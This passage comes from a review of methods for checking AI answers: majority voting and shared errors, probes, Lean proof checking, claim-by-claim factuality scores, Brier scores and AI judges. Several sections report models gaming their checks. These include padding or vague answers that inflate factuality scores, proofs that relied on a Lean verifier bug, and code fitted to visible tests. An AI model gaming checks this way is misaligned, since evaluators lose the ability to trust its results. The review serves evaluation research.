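Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether voting makes answers more truthful. They drew 25 answers from each of five open models, giving 125 votes per question. Each question had two possible answers. The test included 100 questions about facts, 100 about common sense, 100 about events after the models' training, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts.

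Besides a plain majority vote, they tried weighting votes by stated confidence and a method called "surprisingly popular", which picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose 80% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect nearly everyone to agree. The 20% who know that it is Harrisburg also expect most people to say Philadelphia. Philadelphia then gets fewer votes than predicted and Harrisburg gets more, so the method picks Harrisburg. This works only if an informed minority knows what the others will get wrong.

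The researchers tested five methods, and none was consistently more accurate than a single answer. They conclude that agreement can't replace a verifier, but some of their tests are weak evidence for this. On the forecasting questions, each model was right about half the time. The models' answers therefore contained no useful information for a vote to combine, and voting would have failed even if their errors had been unrelated.

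Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also describe questions with two answers as the most favourable setting for voting. In one way this setting is the least favourable, because all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same and can't split the vote. Voting helped with word problems in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used no verifier. This counts against Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' claim that voting succeeds in mathematics because verifiers filter out wrong answers.

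The common-sense results are hard to interpret. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was right in 65% of its individual answers, but its majority answer was right on only 41% of the questions. For both figures to be correct, the model's answers would have to be nearly unanimous when the majority was right and split roughly 40 to 60 when it was wrong. Majorities that narrow should often reverse in a new set of samples. Yet changing the temperature reversed the majority on only 1.5% of the common-sense questions, averaged over the models. It seems more likely that the researchers calculated the two accuracy figures differently.

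On Humanity's Last Exam they report an accuracy of 5.7%, or two questions out of 35, where tossing a coin would get about half right. Part of the reason is almost certainly that the exam's creators tested candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. A yes-or-no question could survive only if those models answered it wrongly, and similar models will probably give the same wrong answer. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because it would hardly have affected the five models in this study if their errors were unrelated to those of the models used for filtering. The score is therefore good evidence that models share errors, but a poor estimate of how often a consensus on a hard question is wrong.

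The later conference version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests that agreement may be a useful warning sign that a question needs extra checking. This is too broad as general advice, because higher agreement went with higher accuracy in all of Ding's tests.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because the researchers knew which model was best only after marking the answers. A user without marked questions might do better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

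Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that if all the models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, no method that chooses among their answers can be right on more than 95%. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That is only 17 problems, so the figure is uncertain. When models had to write their own answers to GPQA Diamond questions, they all failed on the same 12.7%. If they had four options to choose from instead, at least one model in a large group would usually pick the right one, if only by luck.

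A more varied group of models helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 200 groups chosen for diversity with groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks and more right ones on nine. They gave about 0.2 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on TruthfulQA and 4.3 fewer on Humanity's Last Exam, where the reduction came mostly from leaving more questions unanswered.

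### Reading a second model's internal states

Tan and colleagues propose detecting self-consistent errors with a second model, which reads the question and the first model's answer but doesn't generate its own. A probe trained on the second model's internal states estimates whether the answer is wrong, and the method combines this estimate with one from a probe on the first model. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83. The second model has to process the answer only once, but training the probes requires examples already marked right or wrong.

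Tan and colleagues designed this method because models tend to have different self-consistent errors. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest another reason why it works. They trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted, and it did about as well with one model's internal states as with both. A second model may therefore help mainly because it is better at telling true claims from false ones. Tan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When the first model was Qwen2.5 7B, adding a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised the AUROC on TriviaQA by only about 0.005, to 0.87, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.95.

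Detectors of this kind may not work well on new subjects. Gorbett and colleagues' detector had an average AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on other datasets. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that needs no training. It also passes the first model's answer through a second model once, and it detected errors better than the first model's uncertainty signals alone. Semantic entropy could score higher, but it required ten to a hundred times as much computation per question.

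### Asking related questions

A user can also change the question instead of repeating it. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and a user can prove this without knowing which claim is true.

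The check finds only some of the shared errors. On three datasets, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false. The contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% was false. The check misses any case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they will if both have learned the same misprinted date for a bridge.

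Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, use a wider set of related questions. They began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as several other AI agents agreeing on a wrong name, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. They suspected that a model would be less likely to abandon a correct answer if it could also answer questions about related facts correctly.

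To test this, they wrote about eight related questions for each fact. A fact's score is the share of right answers to the main question multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares of right answers to the related questions. They then compared high-scoring and low-scoring facts, using only facts the model had got right every time. When other agents sent misleading messages, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 100% to 82% on the top 35% of facts and from 99% to 71% on the bottom 35%. Three other models showed the same pattern.

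A user can't use the score to check whether an answer is right, because calculating it requires the right answers to both the main question and the related ones. The score measures how well a right answer withstands pressure. Someone unsure about a bridge's opening date could adapt the idea by asking the model about details that are easier to look up, such as the road the bridge carries. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether a model that gets such details right is also more likely to be right about the date.

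### The consistency dilemma

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that more consistent models can be more prone to mistakes. They measured a different kind of consistency, namely whether a model's judgement of its own work matches what it set out to write. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers it. They ran twelve such tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts.

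They compared these consistency scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, such as giving broadly correct advice but leaving out when to seek urgent care. Among models with equal accuracy on a medical exam, a consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

This finding is a reason not to choose a model because it agrees with itself, but it doesn't mean a consistent answer is more likely to be wrong. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. The pattern comes from comparing only ten models, and it became much weaker when the researchers left out a test of whether a model approves an answer with incomplete reasoning. A model that readily approves its own work would look consistent in such tests and also miss its own omissions.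 Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency.

### Measuring the risk of a unanimous answer

Someone deciding whether to trust a unanimous answer needs to know how often such answers are wrong. Most of these studies report other measures, such as AUROC or the overlap between two models' errors. Ding's figures for GPT-4.1 are close to what a user needs, but they come from an older model answering difficult multiple-choice questions.

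A better study would use questions that people really ask, including obscure ones, and wouldn't choose them because models had answered them wrongly. Researchers would check the answers against original sources, so that they didn't mistake an error in the answer key for an error shared by the models. They would ask each question both in open form and as multiple choice with shuffled options, using current models from several companies with reasoning on and off. Some questions should have a wrong answer that is common online, because separate models are most likely to give the same wrong answer to those.

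The study would also have to be large. If 60 unanimous answers all turn out to be right, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 unanimous answers, all correct, for each kind of question. Developers would need to repeat the study whenever they update a model, since the new version may consistently make different mistakes.

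## How to evaluate claims that are hard to check

A patient person can check several hundred answers about bridges and capital cities against original sources. Long proofs, research reports and predictions about next year are harder to check. How much an evaluator can learn about them depends on the available verifier, and mathematics has the best verifiers.

### Proofs and the statements they prove

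The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that it could. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents had the proof about 88 hours after the work began. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

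Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. It makes no difference who wrote the proof or whether the writer cared about truth, so the kernel would reject any proof containing a mistake, even if it came from a model that bullshits in Frankfurt's sense.

The kernel can also expose mistakes that people miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and that Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from Harmonic, translated into Lean. The mathematicians noticed a gap in ChatGPT's draft only after Aristotle had finished. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

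But Lean's kernel checks only the statement someone typed. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can't check whether this is the statement they had in mind. The two can easily differ, for example because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. There, 2 − 3 = 0, so a theorem that looks right may mean something else.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) checks five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants for such mistakes. One problem's assumptions contradicted each other, and because anything follows from a contradiction, a trivial proof passed. The paper's software raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems and demonstrated the fault mechanically in 398 cases, for example with a counterexample. The warning count isn't an error rate, because some warnings are false alarms and the same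 problem can appear in several variants.

The Navier–Stokes proof had some protection against this. OpenAI used a statement from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of mathematical problems in Lean run by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and changed only technical details such as notation. So the people who claimed the proof had not written the statement themselves. The collection can contain errors, and its maintainers have corrected 291 faulty statements. They find some by having AI systems try to prove and disprove every statement, because a surprisingly easy proof often means the statement is wrong.

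Readers also need to know which theorem the proof establishes. In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize problem allows this, but someone who read only the headline might think the proof covered a fluid with no outside force. Sometimes the original question is unclear. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Aristotle's Lean proof at first settled only one reading of the question, and nobody was sure it was the reading Paul Erdős had intended.

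Finally, the checking software can have bugs. Versions of Lean before 4.20 had a bug that let a command report success without a proper check by the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Training rewards a model for whatever the checker accepts, so the model will tend to find loopholes like this. The Lean Language Reference therefore groups unreviewed AI proofs with deliberately deceptive ones. It recommends a tool called comparator, which compares the proof with a trusted copy of the statement and can run several independently written kernels.

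Some mathematicians now wait for a computer to check their proofs before they announce a result. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster released three results with Lean proofs and held back another because its check hadn't finished.

### Code

Programmers usually check code by running it on test cases. Like a proof checker, a test rejects a wrong result no matter who wrote the program, but it covers only the inputs someone thought to try. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has a 61% chance of passing 500 random tests. A model that can see the tests may also write code that passes them but doesn't work on other inputs, so evaluators should keep some tests hidden.

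Lean began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct. A proof about a program can cover every possible input, but someone still has to write down what the program should do, and they can get that wrong, just as mathematicians can misstate a theorem.

### Checking factual text claim by claim

No program can check a biography the way Lean checks a proof. Evaluators break the job into smaller ones instead:

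1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, each stating one fact.
2. Software searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence about each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. The evaluator reports the share of claims with support, called factual precision.

*VeriFastScore* (2025) traces the method back to FActScore, which introduced the score in 2023. In 2024, SAFE used GPT-4 to check each claim, and VeriScore left out opinions and suggestions, which nobody can verify. VeriFastScore saves time by using one small model trained to extract and check all the claims together.

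A claim without support isn't necessarily false, so *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which checks long AI-written research reports, labels each statement "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown". In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) tested six small or older models and found that the largest group of claims was neither supported nor contradicted by the retrieved documents. A low score may therefore result from a poor search as well as a poor answer.

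The opposite mistake, accepting a false claim because many sources repeat it, is harder to notice. If fifty websites have copied a misprinted opening date for Aldermoor Mill Bridge, a search will find plenty of support for it. A published correction doesn't guarantee that a model will use it either. Full Fact reported in August 2026 that several chatbots repeated misinformation about fake content and false claims even after the charity had published articles about them.

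### Why vagueness pays

Suppose a model makes ten specific claims about a bridge, including its date, builder, length and cost, and eight are right, so its precision is 80%. Another model writes that the bridge is a structure and that people can cross it, then adds eight sentences praising its charm. An evaluator that counts only checkable claims finds two, both true, and gives this useless answer a precision of 100%.

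Repetition can also inflate factuality scores. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that Biden is a human. They showed that models trained to write obvious or repetitive claims could score over 80% on FActScore with text that contained almost no information. To prevent this, they remove duplicate claims before scoring and give more weight to informative ones.

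The problem gets worse when developers use precision as a training reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained this way learned to give shorter, less detailed answers. When the researchers also rewarded detail, a model could score well by adding correct but irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers then added a third reward for answers that another model rated above the original model's answer. With all three rewards, precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six tests, and the answers contained 23% more correct facts.

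### Measuring what an answer leaves out

SAFE's creators dealt with short answers by setting a target number of correct facts, K. In the notation of *FactCorrector* (2026), if S of an answer's N claims have support, then

precision = S/N and recall = min(S/K, 1)

Recall measures coverage, and the final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K = 10, the specific answer about the bridge has a precision and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 is 0.8. The vague answer has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33.

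This formula counts correct facts whether or not the user needed them, so the lecture on immigration law would still score well. Newer methods start from a list of what a good answer should contain. Jafari and colleagues extract the list from retrieved documents and weight each fact by its importance. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) describe a test called GAMUT, for which people verified the lists for 1,813 questions about photographs, most taken with smart glasses. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%.

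GAMUT also charges more for an error than for an omission. Leaving aside partial credit and differences in importance, an answer that gets M facts right, misses S and contradicts C scores

(M − 2C) / (M + S + 2C)

If the list for the bridge has ten facts, the specific answer gets eight right and contradicts two, which gives 4/12, or 0.33. The vague answer would score 0.20 even if its two safe claims were on the list. But if the specific answer had three errors instead of two, its score would drop to 0.08, below the vague answer's. Measuring coverage still requires deciding how heavily to penalize errors, as Kalai and colleagues' approach does.

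For most subjects, nobody can list every relevant fact. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) avoided this problem by using Formula 1 races, where timing data show when each driver stopped, which tyres the team fitted and whether a manoeuvre worked. Six models explained the teams' decisions in three languages. The table shows two of the models.

| Model and language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
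|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3, English | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| grok-4.3, Portuguese | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6, English | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6, Portuguese | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of the six models and the lowest F1, while claude-sonnet-4-6 had the lowest precision and the highest F1. This reversal, which Santillana presents as the main finding, is the most extreme case. In English, grok-4.3 had the highest F1 and the second-highest precision. The safer conclusion is that precision alone can hide a large loss of content, as it did for grok-4.3 in Portuguese. When Santillana told five models to state every fact the data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

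### Forecasts

No one can check a forecast when it is made, but a precise one can be checked later. "Aldermoor Mill Bridge may need repairs soon" is too vague ever to check. A forecaster can instead give a probability to "The council will close the bridge for repairs before July 2027", which readers can check by that date.

To score such forecasts, evaluators need a rule that doesn't reward exaggeration. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score is a well-known example. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes that the bridge has a 70% chance of closing and states the probability q, the expected score is

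0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

This is lowest when q is 0.7. The last column of the table shows what happens if the evaluator forgets to square the difference.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected score without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The difference is squared because forecasters would otherwise do best by claiming to be certain even when they aren't. Saying 50% every time doesn't earn a good score either, since it always gets a mediocre 0.25. The logarithmic penalty used to train language models is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report the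 probabilities they believe.

Proper scoring still takes many questions. A forecaster who says 80% whenever the true chance is 70% loses only 0.01 per question on average, so showing the overconfidence clearly would take more than 300 unrelated questions.

The forecasting site Metaculus compared people with AI systems in this way. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which covers questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

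This is unusually good evidence of skill, because the bots made their forecasts before the outcomes existed, so the outcomes couldn't have been in their training data. But this kind of test works only for questions whose answers become known within months, not for questions such as how a coal tax will affect temperatures in 2100.

### The case for AI judges

Many questions will never have an answer key, such as whether a legal argument is persuasive or a research summary is balanced. In these cases, evaluators increasingly ask a language model, called an AI judge, to rate or compare answers. Claim-by-claim checks also use AI judges to decide whether a document supports a claim.

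Cost is one reason to use AI judges, but the best argument for them is that human experts make many mistakes too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid test claims in the reports that they already knew to be right or wrong, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. The researchers had introduced errors into four in five of the test claims, so a person who rejected everything would probably have scored about 80%. The specialists seem to have trusted the reports too much.

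Huang and colleagues then used AI systems to challenge the existing verdicts. When a system disagreed with a verdict, it had to give evidence, and a specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Some of the gain may come from rechecking the claims, but the experiment suggests that people are better at choosing between two arguments than at finding every error unaided. The researchers' own AI checker was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on the resulting test. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because AI checkers had helped revise the verdicts used to score it.

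Judges can also agree closely with people when the question is narrow, as in *SPINE*, where the judge only had to decide whether a model had asserted a particular falsehood.

A judge's agreement with experts can be misleading. If 90% of the answers in a test are right, a judge that approves everything will agree with a perfect expert 90% of the time and never catch an error. Krumdick and colleagues studied judges using expert marks on 1,200 answers to business and finance questions. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), judges without a reference answer agreed with the experts mainly on questions they could have answered correctly themselves. They are therefore least dependable on questions they can't answer, which is where an evaluator most needs help.

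### What a consistency filter lets through

A single model judge may be wrong, so an evaluator might reword the question, ask again and keep only the verdicts that stay the same. Zhang and colleagues measured how many errors remain after this kind of filtering. They tested models' answers to finance questions, not their verdicts on other models' answers. The result is still relevant to judges because a judge's verdict is also a model's answer to a question.

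The study used 200 questions from each of four sets, three based on professional finance exams and one, FinQA, on calculations from financial tables. It altered each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant details, with three versions of each kind of change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then answered the originals and the altered versions. This gave 23,170 sets of answers, each with a consistency score from 0 to 1. The filter accepted any set that scored at least 0.8.

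| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Rejected as inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The filter accepted 60% of the errors, but it also accepted 90% of all answers, and most consistent answers were correct. It reduced the error rate by a third, which is useful, but most of the errors were still in the group that an evaluator would call reliable. In 78% of these accepted errors, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

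The share of errors that passed ranged by subject from 48% on the easiest exam to 83% on FinQA. Asking a second model would have caught only some of them, because the two models shared 159 consistent errors, about three and a half times as many as Zhang and colleagues calculated for models that fail independently.

Zhang and colleagues also say that a stricter threshold would hardly help, since the proportion of consistent errors barely changed between thresholds of 0.6 and 1. Their scoring formula explains much of this. With four answers, one differing answer lowers the score to 0.59, so any higher threshold requires nearly complete agreement. The totals also count the same question once for each kind of change, so the 2,014 errors come from far fewer separate mistakes.

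### What to report when there is no verifier

An evaluator who can't verify answers can still report what the judges did, but shouldn't call their agreement accuracy. In *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs*, for example, Mousavi Davoudi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2025) had four models write difficult probability questions and answer each other's. They measured "reliability" by whether the majority answer matched that of the model that wrote the question, so a wrong answer counted as reliable if that model and the majority made the same mistake.

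A useful report would include who the judges were, what instructions they received and whether they saw a reference answer. It would also include how often the verdicts changed when the evaluator reordered the answers or reworded the question, and how many cases the judges left undecided. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting three figures if people can check even a small random sample: the error rate among accepted answers, the share of all errors that the filter accepted, and the share that the model repeated identically.

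The report should also distinguish the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts from the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half of all the answers are right, about 17% of those it accepts will be wrong. If the questions are so hard that only one answer in ten is right, the same judge's accepted answers will be wrong about 65% of the time.

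### When a judge could replace a verifier

To show that a judge can stand in for a verifier, researchers would have to test it where a verifier exists but the judge can't use it. They could give the judge informal proofs with planted flaws and compare its verdicts with a proof checker's. They could have it rate the arguments behind forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. They could also ask it to assess claimed opening dates for obscure bridges, then check its verdicts against newspapers from the opening week that it hasn't seen. The judge should be unable to answer many of the questions itself.

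Next, researchers would train a model to score well with the judge and measure the judge's errors again. A judge that catches ordinary mistakes may still wrongly reward answers from a model trained to raise its scores, just as the precision score rewarded the facts about immigration law.

If the judge passed these tests in several fields, we would have a reason to trust it in a similar field with no verifier. That reason would be weaker if the judge's accuracy fell as the questions got harder, because the questions without a verifier may be even harder.
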